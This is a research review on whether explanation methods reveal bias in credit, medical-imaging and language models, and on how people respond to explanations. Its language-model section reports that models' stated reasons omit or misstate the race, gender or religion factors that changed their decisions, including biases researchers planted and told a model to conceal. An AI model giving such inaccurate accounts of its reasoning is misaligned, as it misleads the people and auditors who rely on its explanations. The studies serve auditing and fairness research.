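The largest evaluation of commercial tools concerned the causes of disparities. FinRegLab, a US nonprofit that researches financial technology, conducted it with researchers at Stanford. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) evaluated tools from seven companies and several open-source tools on the same credit models. These included a logistic regression, boosted trees and two neural networks, all trained on US credit-bureau records from 2009 to 2017. The most complex models used hundreds of inputs.

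The tools had to identify the inputs most closely related to a model's disparities. The researchers tested these choices by giving the chosen inputs the same distribution in each group and measuring how much the disparity fell. They also changed the chosen inputs in a favourable direction and compared the effect with that of changing random inputs or inputs closely correlated with the chosen ones.

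Some tools passed both tests, and a handful of inputs accounted for a large part of the disparity. Others did no better than random selection. The best and worst tools differed more on complex models, which is where lenders most need help. The more accurate tools tended to give similar results, particularly once the researchers grouped related inputs, such as mortgage payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late.

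*AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods for tabular data, also found that no method was best in all conditions. It warns that people who choose a method by reputation may get plausible but inaccurate explanations. A lender therefore can't assume its tool works just because another lender's did, even if both use SHAP.

Blattner and colleagues acknowledge that because they used real data, they had no list of true causes to check the answers against. They could compare tools with each other and with random choices, but couldn't confirm that the chosen inputs caused the disparities. Their data provider also required them to mask the inputs' descriptions, which kept the companies from using much of their knowledge of credit. Since the task began with the disparity, it tested how well the tools trace unfairness more than how well they detect it.

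Correctly tracing disparities to particular inputs did not make the disparities easy to fix. When the researchers followed companies' recommendations to drop a few of the inputs that contributed most, fairness didn't improve significantly and the models predicted repayment significantly less well. Automated methods that built fairness into training produced much better compromises between fairness and accuracy. Papanikou and colleagues' results suggest that dropping inputs did little for fairness because other inputs can take over their role.

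### Planting a signal in images

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted the bias themselves, so they controlled exactly what the model had learned. None of the tabular studies so far did this. They used hand X-rays labelled by bone age, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In each experiment they added an irrelevant signal (a hospital's text tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. For example, they pasted the tag onto the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty.

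They then confirmed that the models had learned the shortcut by adding the signal to other images. They counted a model as biased if this switched more than 85% of its predictions to the affected class, and as clean if every signal they tried switched fewer than 10%.

The researchers tested four saliency map methods by measuring how similar pairs of maps looked. On their scale, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 indicate weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The table gives the range of scores across the four methods for the hospital tag.

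| Images | Biased model's map compared with the tag's location | Clean model's map compared with the tag's location | Biased and clean models' maps compared, no tag present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 | 0.35–0.75 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.32–0.66 |
| Dogs | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 | 0.39–0.64 |

When the tag was in the image, the biased models' maps usually highlighted it, but so did the clean models' maps. On the dog photographs, the simplest method highlighted the tag slightly more accurately for the clean model (0.76) than for the biased one (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on it.

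The last column represents an engineer who doesn't suspect the tag and examines only ordinary images. A high score means that a biased model's maps look just like a clean model's, so the engineer would see nothing wrong. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods fail in this situation. Their scale suggests a slightly different reading, because three of the four methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, which means the maps did differ noticeably. But an engineer normally has no clean copy of the model for comparison. Even with one, a difference between two maps of an untagged hand wouldn't suggest that a hospital tag was the cause.

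*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more positive assessment. It proposes a way to compare all types of explainer when the signal is unknown, and argues that some may be effective. Its practical use would still depend on whether an auditor could turn a statistical difference between explanations into a specific suspicion.

The background blur was harder to detect than the tag or the stripes. All the saliency methods detected it poorly, even when the researchers knew it was there.

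Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how much a model's output depends on a concept that the user chooses. TCAV revealed the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms than the saliency maps, but only when the user chose those concepts to test. A third kind of explanation ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. It placed more tagged images near the top for biased models, provided the user had picked a tagged image to explain.

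In an accompanying study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed model for use. Those who didn't know about the planted signals gave the biased model a median rating of 3 with any of the three explanations, and 4 without one. The explanations made them more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Among those warned about the signals, only the TCAV group's median fell to 2.

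A hospital tag is easier to detect than most social biases because it occupies one patch of the image. Ceccon and colleagues found that a model could identify a patient's gender from a chest X-ray almost perfectly, but that information probably isn't confined to one patch, which makes it more like the blur than the tag.

### Heatmaps for chest X-rays

Bel Bordes and Perotti (2024), in *Auditing Fairness and Explainability in Chest X-Ray Image Classifiers*, studied a disparity that had not been deliberately introduced. They rebuilt a published diagnostic model on three large collections of X-rays. The model missed some diseases, including fluid around the lungs, more often in women and younger patients, and others, including an enlarged heart, more often in men and older patients.

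The researchers then generated heatmaps with four methods and compared them with boxes that annotators had drawn around the signs of disease. Their accuracy varied widely by disease. For one popular method, GradCAM, the overlap with the box (0 for none and 1 for a perfect match) averaged 0.56 for an enlarged heart and 0.02 for small nodules. But the heatmaps were about as accurate for the patient groups for whom the model performed poorly as for everyone else.

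This offers limited reassurance because the comparison covered only 574 cases in which the model had correctly found the disease. It excluded the missed cases that made up the unfairness. Bel Bordes and Perotti also warn that the small number of annotated images gave the comparison low statistical power.

Most medical images have no such boxes, so the researchers tried two measures of heatmap quality that don't need them. One did not correlate with accuracy as judged by the boxes. For the other, they blacked out the most important regions first and measured how the model's confidence fell, but blacking out random regions often lowered it nearly as much. They concluded that they couldn't compare explanation quality between groups without a reliable way to measure it. Comparing missed diagnoses between groups was much easier and had already revealed the problem.

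### Which biases do explanations reveal?

Whether the auditor has group labels matters most when the model uses a proxy for an attribute such as sex or race. If the model takes the attribute itself as an input, the auditor who runs the explanation already has that column and can compare groups. The experiments therefore fall into three situations: the model uses the attribute directly, it uses a proxy and the auditor has group labels, or it uses a proxy and the auditor has no labels. In each, it also matters whether the auditor suspects a particular bias.

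| Situation | Auditor suspects a particular bias | Auditor has no particular suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Direct use of the protected attribute | Signed attributions and counterfactuals usually reveal it, with some misses for race | An importance ranking may draw attention to it, but doesn't show whom it hurts |
| Proxy, with group labels | The better tools identify inputs that account for much of the disparity | A classifier trained on all the attributions can find a difference without a list of suspects |
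| Proxy, without group labels | The auditor can see whether the suspected input matters, but not whether it disadvantages a group | No experiment here shows reliable detection |

The image experiments mostly belong in the bottom row. A planted tag acts much like a proxy, and the saliency maps contained no information about which patients or dogs it affected. Knowing what to look for helped but also led to false alarms.

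The successes in the middle row depend on the same labels that an outcome test uses, so the explanation mainly helps to find the cause of the bias. The bottom row describes many real audits, since lenders and employers often don't record ethnicity. In those audits, an explanation that shows no sign of bias is very weak evidence that the model is fair.

None of these studies reports how often the methods miss unfairness or raise false alarms, so they don't establish how reliable the methods are. Measuring those rates would require many models, some fair and some unfair by an agreed measure, and a fixed rule for deciding when an explanation counts as a warning. Jain and colleagues' shuffled race column and Adebayo and colleagues' clean models come closest, because they show what an explanation looks like when there is nothing to find.

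## Do explanations of language models disclose bias?

Employers use language models to screen job applicants, and online platforms can use them to moderate comments. The input to these models is free text, so an auditor has no column for sex or postcode whose attribution they can check. The models can also generate explanations of their own decisions, which look much more like human explanations than a list of SHAP values does.

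Attributions can identify decisions that depend on explicit identity words such as "Black" or "she". The reasons a model writes for its decisions are less informative, because most models rarely mention race or gender even when changing either one changes the decision. Researchers can also look for bias in a model's internal calculations, but any bias they find there doesn't necessarily affect its decisions.

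### Proxies in free text

Removing names from CVs does little to hide candidates' ethnicity and gender from language models. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) generated 100 CVs without names for jobs in Singapore. They then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men and women from four ethnic groups, without changing the qualifications. The models they tested inferred ethnicity and gender with scores above 0.9, where 1 is perfect. One model could infer ethnicity from the languages alone.

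Tan and colleagues also had 18 models compare or score the CVs. The models tended to favour details associated with Chinese and White men. An attribution chart for one of these CVs might show some weight on "Tamil" and some on a dance club, and an auditor would have to recognise both as proxies.

### Attributions on identity words

The most thorough test of attributions for language models concerns hate speech and is limited to explicit identity words. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested 16 variants of attribution methods on two datasets of online comments, Civil Comments and Jigsaw. They trained two older, smaller models, BERT and RoBERTa, to classify comments as toxic or not. They also prompted three chat models, one from the Llama family and two from Qwen, to do the same without further training.

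Every comment mentioned a race, gender or religion. To measure bias in a single prediction, the researchers swapped the identity words for those of another group and recorded the change in the model's output:

U(x) = | f(x) − average of f(x with the group swapped) |

Here f is the probability the model gives to its original answer. If a model is 80% sure that a comment is toxic when it is about Black people, and 70% sure when it is about White people, U is 10 percentage points.

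They then took the largest attribution, ignoring its sign, that each method gave to any identity word in the comment. If the method detects bias, comments with large attributions should also have large values of U. The researchers calculated the correlation between the two separately for each group and each predicted label, and averaged the results without their signs. These are some of the correlations for race on Civil Comments:

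| Method | What it measures | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring sign | Change in output when the word is hidden | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Attention | Weight the model gives the word while processing the text | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, overall size | Sensitivity to small changes in the word's internal code | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| KernelSHAP | Estimated Shapley value | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Gradient, average | The same sensitivities, with positive and negative ones cancelling | 0.06 | 0.06 |

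Occlusion, with the signs of its scores ignored, was the best method for BERT, and gradient magnitude tied for best on Qwen3-4B. KernelSHAP, the only version of SHAP in the study, was among the worst for Qwen3-4B. Even the best correlation for that model, 0.32, is fairly weak. Occlusion also has an advantage in this comparison because hiding an identity word is almost the same experiment as swapping it.

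An auditor couldn't have used fidelity to pick the methods that best detect bias. On Qwen3-4B, one gradient-based method matched the model's behaviour better when the researchers averaged its values than when they used the values' overall size. But the averaged version had a correlation of 0.04 with bias, compared with 0.25 for the version based on overall size.

Wang and colleagues also compared attributions with the model's own explanations of its predictions. They asked Qwen3-4B whether bias influenced each answer, and separately asked it to list the five words that influenced the answer most. They counted a list as a warning if it included an identity word. They also asked a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, to judge Qwen3-4B's predictions. If a method works, swapping the identity group should change flagged predictions more than unflagged ones.

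| How the researchers flagged predictions | Number flagged | Average change if flagged (points) | Average change if not (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half by gradient size | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-4B lists an identity word | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B says the answer was biased | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3-4B says its answer was biased | 86 | 0.07 | 2.59 |

The attributions separated the predictions far better than either model's judgement did. When Qwen3-4B did report bias, it was usually wrong, since swapping the group barely changed those answers. The gradient's result looks stronger here than a correlation of 0.32 would suggest, perhaps because the table combines groups and labels that the correlations kept separate.

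Attributions were much less useful for choosing the fairest of several models. The researchers compared versions of each model that they had trained or prompted in different ways to reduce bias, and ranked them by their average attribution on identity words. No attribution method consistently did as well as swapping identities in a few hundred comments, which ranked the versions of the chat models perfectly. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training and prompting meant to reduce bias also alter the attributions, so a smaller attribution in one version doesn't necessarily mean less bias.

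Neither approach predicted the gaps between groups in accuracy or error rates better than chance, so these results provide little evidence about the disparities that an outcome test measures.

Penalising models during training for giving identity words large attributions usually shrank the gap in false negative rates between groups, often with little loss of accuracy. The researchers also checked whether the penalty merely hid the remaining bias from the explanations. Occlusion and most of the methods based on overall size still detected it, but attention became much less reliable.

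All these results depend on identity words the researchers could list in advance. A short list of pronouns worked nearly as well as the full list of gendered words, but the study didn't test proxies such as dialect. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that hate speech detectors are biased against African-American English. A comment in that dialect that didn't name a group would have had no identity word to swap or check for attribution, and the study would have excluded it.

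The study also left out models that reason in writing before they answer. Attributions for those models pointed mostly to the reasoning rather than the original comment, so an auditor would have to examine the reasoning.

### What models leave out of their reasons

Many language models can write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps that leads to an answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence against treating this text as a record of how the model decided. They wrote questions that could elicit a stereotyped choice and included other details that could be used to justify it. The models' explanations sometimes concealed the bias.

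*Walk the Talk?* (2025) repeated this test with 30 of the questions and measured how much each part of a question affected the answer and how often the explanation mentioned that part. The explanations consistently left out people's identities, whether or not identity had affected the answer. An explanation that doesn't mention race is therefore no evidence that race didn't affect the answer.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found the same problem in hiring. They gave models real CVs with names that suggested a Black or White man or woman, and told the models not to discriminate. With short, simple prompts, the race gap in interview rates was close to zero. It grew when they added realistic details, such as a description of the company from its careers page. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini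 2.5 Flash had race gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points, and the largest gap in any of the main results was 12 points. The gaps favoured Black candidates over White candidates and women over men, and the gender gaps were generally smaller.

Asking the three models to reason first removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and neither method found any mention of race or gender. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. For 63 CVs, changing only the candidate's apparent race or gender reversed the decision. The model's reasoning didn't acknowledge race or gender in any of these cases.

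Karvonen and Marks chose which biases to look for. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates that step. Its system has a language model read a few applications and suggest details that might affect decisions. The system then writes two versions of each application that differ in one such detail, and tests whether the difference shifts decisions in a consistent direction. If it does, the system checks the reasoning in the cases where the decision changed. It classifies the bias as unstated if at most 30% of those responses give the detail as a reason.

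The researchers tested seven models, all from 2025, on hiring, loans and university admissions. Most of the unstated biases changed acceptance rates by 2 to 6 percentage points. Every effect of gender favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group. The system also found biases that the researchers hadn't planned to look for, such as a preference for formal writing in loan applications.

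Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. The explanation for the rejection was the applicant's debt relative to income, while the explanation for the approval was that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debt. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but only 12% of the responses where the decision changed included religion as a reason. A lender could have cited the debt in a refusal letter, and the applicant would have had no reason to suspect that religion affected the decision.

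Some models do mention demographics. Grok 4.1 Fast cited one race-related detail in 67.5% of its initial responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But Grok's responses sometimes mentioned an applicant's background only to call it "irrelevant to financial underwriting". The system counts this as stating the factor, so a model could pass the check even if it used race and its explanation denied this.

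Arcuschin and colleagues also planted biases in one model by giving it instructions, and told it to conceal half of them. The system found 34 of the 40 concealed biases, a miss rate of 15%. They didn't include unbiased models in this test, so it doesn't measure how often the system would wrongly flag a fair model. The system detected the biases by changing the applications and comparing the decisions, not by relying on the model's reasons.

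An auditor shouldn't assume that bias always runs in the same direction. The models in Tan and colleagues' study favoured men from two ethnic groups. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested thirteen models, and only GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured men, by 1.9 points. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.8 points, and GPT-5.4-mini had no measurable gap. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), a November audit of a recruitment model called JEV, still found small biases, particularly when names signalled the applicant's group.

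Requiring a model to give a reason doesn't reliably make its decision fairer. Tan and colleagues asked models for a two- or three-sentence explanation before each verdict, and this increased the disparities for some models.

### Looking inside the model

A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations, which it updates at each layer. If a model has inferred an applicant's race, its activations may contain that information even when its written reasoning doesn't.

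Karvonen and Marks used this to remove bias. At each layer, they compared the average activations for texts about people of different races or genders. The difference between two averages gives a direction u, and they moved every activation v to the midpoint b along that direction:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

For example, if White-associated texts average 3 along the direction and Black-associated texts average 1, the edit sets every text's value to 2. In four models with public weights, the edit typically reduced the gaps in interview rates to under 1 point, and always to under 2.5. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

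The edit also worked when a candidate's college was a proxy for race. Models favoured candidates who listed Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those who listed Georgetown or Emory. Neutralising the race direction greatly reduced this gap, even though the researchers had found that direction in unrelated texts. This is good evidence that the models were responding at least partly to race, although a college may also signal prestige or location. No attribution or written reason discussed so far has shown as directly what information a model used from a proxy.

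A more common tool is the probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a person's group from the model's activations. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) shows that a probe's score depends heavily on the test texts. On the same scale that Ceccon and colleagues use, where random guessing scores 0.5, probes scored about 1.0 when every text named a group, but 0.55 to 0.75 on more realistic collections.

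Simple arithmetic explains much of the drop. Suppose a share α of texts reveals the group, and the probe recognises all of them perfectly. When the probe ranks one text from each group, it gets the order right if either text reveals its group. If neither does, which happens with probability (1 − α)², it has to guess. The best possible score is therefore:

1 − (1 − α)² / 2

When 30% of texts reveal the group, the score can reach only about 0.76, however clearly the model represents gender or race. A low score may therefore mean only that few texts mentioned a group or that the auditor had too few texts. Hai and Li calculate how many texts an audit needs and find that the number roughly quadruples when the share of texts containing the signal halves.

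Finding gender in a model's activations doesn't show that gender affects its decisions, because the model has to understand "she" to read a CV properly. To test for an effect, researchers change the activations and see whether the decisions change.

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, tested Gemma-3-12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.3% of applications with White-associated names and 27.1% of those with Black-associated names, a difference well within chance. But the average difference between the model's activations for the two groups grew through almost all of its layers. When the researchers amplified this difference and added it to the activations for approved White applicants, the model rejected nearly all of them. Shifting the activations for rejected Black applicants in the opposite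 direction rarely got them approved.

They interpret this as a suppressed bias that can still affect decisions. The large size of the changes weakens this evidence. The original difference was about 1% of the size of a typical activation, and they had to multiply it by 40 to reverse almost all the approvals. As a check, they repeated the test with pairs of names from the same racial group, which had much less effect. But those differences were also much smaller to begin with, so the same multiplier changed the activations less. In a Qwen model, the effect was strongest for Black applicants instead, and a Llama model gave no reliable result.

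Tripathy and Buckmann also tried sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into thousands of separate features, ideally with one recognisable meaning each. If one feature represented race, an auditor could see when it was active. Tripathy and Buckmann found no such feature, perhaps because the model spreads the information across many of them. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) reports that, in models that grade speaking tests, sparse autoencoders weakened the signal used to measure bias, so they were no improvement on examining the activations directly.

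In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for a model's impression of a person's expertise and found a direction in its activations that separates expert from novice self-descriptions. Shifting activations along this direction changed hiring decisions. In one small model, shifting them one way raised the hiring rate from 50% to 75%, and shifting them the other way lowered it to 25%. They report that this internal measure of expertise differed between demographic groups even though hiring rates did not. Their evidence on race and gender is mixed, however, because they also report that differences between those groups were not significant in a related question-answering test.

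If a model approves both groups at the same rate and changing the name almost never changes the decision, a difference in its activations isn't a disparity, but it may still be a useful warning. In Karvonen and Marks's experiments, one model's race gap rose from 2 to 11 points when the researchers added details about the company to the prompt. An auditor who finds a strong internal signal for race should therefore repeat the test with the employer's actual prompts.

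## Do people who read explanations notice unfair decisions?

Explanations can help people notice unfairness when a model uses gender directly, but in the one experiment that compared the two cases, they didn't help when the model used a proxy for gender. Noticing unfairness also doesn't reliably lead to fairer decisions. In several experiments, people who saw explanations treated groups less equally than people who saw only the model's predictions. Telling people that a model is biased seems to work better, but someone has to find the bias first.

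### Gender and women's colleges

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied 350 people in the US, recruited online, who judged loan applicants with a model's help. Each participant saw 20 applicants, one at a time. Each profile gave the loan's size and purpose, the applicant's occupation, employment status and state, and the model's prediction of whether the applicant would repay on time. Participants then made their own prediction, which the researchers treated as a decision to approve or reject the loan.

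The applicants were real borrowers from Prosper, an American online lender, but the researchers invented their genders and universities. They assigned genders so that 60% of men and 40% of women repaid on time. One type of model used gender, and the other used the applicant's university, with women's colleges as a proxy for gender. In every set of ten applicants, the model approved three of the five men and two of the five women, so women's approval rate was 67% of men's.

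The researchers divided participants into six groups. Two groups saw each applicant's gender, and the other four saw the university. Half the groups also saw a bar chart of how much each listed input had raised or lowered the model's prediction. The model was a weighted sum, and the charts came directly from its weights, so poor fidelity can't explain the results. After the first ten applicants, all groups learned that the model favoured men. Two of the four university groups also learned which universities were linked to women.

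After each set of ten, participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the model was fair across genders. They could also give unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with it. The researchers calculated the ratio of women's to men's approval rates from the participants' decisions, and estimated how accurate those decisions were. For the first ten applicants, before anyone had heard about the bias, the bar charts had these effects:

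| Effect of seeing explanations | Model used gender | Model used university |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model's fairness (1–5) | −0.89 | +0.11 (not significant) |
| People who gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing (points) | +33 | −3 (not significant) |
| Approval rate for women (points) | −13 | −7 |
| Approval rate for men (points) | −4 (not significant) | 0 |
| Women's approval rate divided by men's | −0.13 | −0.10 |
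| Accuracy (points) | +4 | +2 |

People who saw a bar for gender were much more likely to call the model unfair, but as a group they also approved fewer women. People who saw a bar for the university also approved fewer women, and they were no more likely to call the model unfair.

The participants' written reasons suggest why. When the chart included gender, many said they had tried to ignore it, and those who mentioned gender when judging a woman tended to approve her or stay neutral. In the university groups, people without charts relied on their own opinions of the schools, while some of those with charts apparently adopted the model's view, describing women's colleges as bad and mixed ones as good. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations may help people rationalise a model's unfair predictions instead of challenging them.

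The scoring may exaggerate this effect. The researchers counted a neutral answer as agreement with the model, so a participant who doubted the model's rejection of a woman but wouldn't commit to approving her was recorded as rejecting her. The gain in accuracy also comes from the invented data, in which women repaid less often. Whether the participants' decisions got worse depends on whether that difference represents past bias in the records, as the researchers intended, or a real difference in risk.

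### Judging a model by the highlighted words

A second experiment shows how much readers' sense of fairness depends on which inputs an explanation includes. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 people to decide whether short online biographies belonged to professors or teachers, a task similar to the one recruiters face when they search for candidates online.

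The researchers trained one model that could use only job-related words, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and another that could use only words that predict gender, including "she" and "husband" but also less obvious ones such as "dance" and "engineering". They picked 14 biographies for which both models gave the same recommendations. Eight of the recommendations were correct. The six mistakes all matched stereotypes, with both models labelling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

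One group of participants saw only the recommendations. The other two also saw LIME explanations, which coloured the most influential words. One of these groups saw the job-related model's words, and the other saw the gendered model's. On a scale from 1 (unfair) to 5 (fair), people rated the job-related model 3.53 on average and the gendered model 2.54.

Since the two models made identical recommendations, the difference in ratings can only have come from the words. Readers were much less critical of one model because its reasons looked relevant, even though it made all the same stereotyped mistakes. Judging models by whether their reasons look relevant could also cause false alarms about models that use gender harmlessly. Schoeffer and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people became more accepting of sensitive inputs after learning that these inputs made a model more accurate or evened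 out its errors between groups.

People also overrode the model 4.5 percentage points more often when the highlighted words were gendered than when they were job-related, according to Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary. Across both groups, people who considered the model least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% for those who considered it most fair.

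But the extra overrides were no more accurate, because correct and incorrect ones increased together. A highlighted "she" may be reason to distrust a model, but it doesn't show whether a particular woman is a professor. The models labelled six women as teachers, and three of them were. A participant who reversed all six labels would have corrected three mistakes and made three new ones. Average accuracy was 59.5% without explanations, 56.9% with job-related words and 58.0% with gendered words, and the differences were not statistically significant. The models themselves were right about 57% of the biographies.

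Explanations that showed gendered words reduced the disparity between men and women. Without explanations, participants mistook 41.3% of female professors and 21.9% of male professors for teachers. If "professor" is the favourable outcome, this is a gap in false negative rates of about 19 percentage points. The gap fell to 9.7 points among participants who saw gendered words, partly because they mistook more male professors for teachers. It grew among those who saw job-related words.

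With gendered explanations, the staff had only made different mistakes, but an employer that measured only this gap might conclude that they had learned to spot the model's mistakes. Some people would still count the result as progress, because the errors no longer fell so disproportionately on women. But this change depended on the model using words that readers associated with gender. If a model relied on subtler proxies, its explanations might look more like the job-related ones, which made the disparity worse.

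### When bias looks like useful information

In the loan and biography experiments, participants could gain financially from discriminating only if it made their predictions more accurate. *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness* (Wang, Liang and Yin, 2023) studied a task in which people could earn money by using the price differences behind a model's bias. Participants acted as travel agents who bid for one-night rentals in New York. They earned more by bidding low, but nothing if they bid below the host's minimum price.

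Each listing showed the host's race along with other details. Most participants also saw a model's prediction of the host's lowest price. One version of the model predicted noticeably lower prices for Black hosts, while researchers had trained the other to remove most of that difference. Half of the participants who saw predictions also saw SHAP values, which coloured each detail red if it raised the predicted price and blue if it lowered it. For the more biased model, the colours consistently showed that having a Black host lowered the predicted price by a relatively large amount.

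The researchers analysed bids from 459 people, measuring each bid as a share of the client's budget. People with the more biased model typically bid 8.2 percentage points less to Black hosts than to White ones, while those with the less biased model bid 0.4 points less. Across both models, SHAP explanations increased the typical difference from 1.1 to 2.3 points.

Participants also bid on two very similar listings in a row, after being told that the second host was of a different race. The typical difference between the two bids was zero without explanations and 3.6 points ($7.20 on a $200 budget) with them, so making race explicit didn't prevent unequal bids.

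This is weaker evidence of harm than the loan experiment. The explanations had small effects, which were significant only when the researchers combined the results for the two versions of the model. In direct comparisons between groups, explanations made no significant difference for people using the more biased model.

The researchers also measured how closely each bid followed the model:

influence = (participant's bid − average bid without a model) / (model's prediction − average bid without a model)

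If people without a model bid $150 on average and the model predicts $130, a participant who bids $140 has an influence score of 0.5. When the model's prediction was below what people would otherwise have bid, users of the more biased model lowered their bids further toward it for Black hosts than for White hosts. Explanations seemed to strengthen this tendency, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

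Wang, Liang and Yin suggest that explanations made the bias look like a real pattern in the data. In a sense it was one, since comparable listings cost an average of $135 from Black hosts and $162 from White hosts. Participants who wanted a bonus had a reason to use that difference. The researchers didn't ask whether people considered the model unfair, so some may have noticed the bias and profited from it anyway, which a better explanation wouldn't prevent.

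The effect didn't last. When participants made ten more bids without the model, no two groups differed significantly. But participants had used the model for only ten bids, without feedback, so they had little chance to learn from it.

### Clinicians and biased diagnoses

Professional expertise doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

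Each clinician diagnosed two patients without a model, three with a standard model, and three with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. Without a model, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
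| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 |

The heatmaps may have helped slightly with the biased model, but the 2.3-point improvement was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). They might therefore have made matters slightly worse, or prevented more than half of the damage from the biased model.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. To recognise the bias, a clinician would have had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, infer that the model was responding to its density, and realise that density was a proxy for age. People in the loan experiment faced a similar task when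 they saw a large negative bar for a women's college, but most clinicians probably know more about bones and age than most of those participants knew about colleges.

The study measured accuracy across all patients, so it doesn't show whether clinicians' mistakes affected one group more than others. The study still matters for fairness, because a clinician who can't tell that a model is relying on age can't correct for it.

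Research on explanations and accuracy has found similar problems even where no one had deliberately introduced bias. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of studies with clinicians, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. A model's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding saliency maps raised it to 88.5%, not a significant further gain. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a broader review, finds that explanations have often failed to help people judge when to rely on a model, and in many studies made them worse at it.

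### Telling readers about the bias

Halfway through the loan experiment, the researchers gave participants the result of an outcome test, in which the model had approved 60% of men and 40% of women. They also told participants to follow the four-fifths rule.

Participants in two of the university groups also saw a chart of how strongly each university was linked to gender. The other two groups learned only that models can discriminate through proxies, such as postcode for race. The table shows how the university groups changed between the first ten applicants and the second ten.

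| What people learned | Explanations shown? | Change in fairness rating | Change in women's approval rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's bias | No | −0.21 (not significant) | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Model's bias | Yes | −0.43 | +0.10 |
| Bias and link between universities and gender | No | −0.42 | +0.06 (not significant) |
| Bias and link between universities and gender | Yes | −0.66 | +0.16 |

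Information about the bias made decisions significantly more equal only when people also had explanations. This makes sense because someone who knows that women's colleges are a proxy can use the chart to see how much attending one hurt a particular applicant. Among people with both kinds of information and a chart, the approval rate for women rose 10 percentage points in the second half, and the rate for men did not change significantly.

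Some of this improvement may have come from practice, or from the fairness questions that everyone answered between the two halves. But people without explanations answered the same questions, and their decisions became only slightly more equal, so practice and the questions probably don't explain all of the improvement. The instruction to follow the four-fifths rule may also have mattered, since it gave people a standard for a fair result.

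The improvement mostly reversed the damage that explanations had done in the first half. Goyal and colleagues also compared people who received both explanations and full information with people who received neither. The first group was better at recognising the model's unfairness, but its approval ratio was only 0.03 higher, which was not significant. The researchers therefore don't recommend the combination as a way to make decisions fairer, but they suggest that organisations already showing explanations may want to disclose known biases alongside them.

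When the model used gender directly, disclosing the bias to people who saw explanations raised women's approval rate by 8 points. The approval ratio rose by 0.09, which did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance. Participants' ratings of the model's fairness barely changed, probably because many had already recognised the problem.

Even full information didn't persuade everyone. Some participants couldn't remember which universities admitted only women. Others acknowledged the bias but still agreed with the model or stayed neutral. One wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". In Adebayo and colleagues' study of dog photographs, the warning about planted signals had a similarly limited effect.

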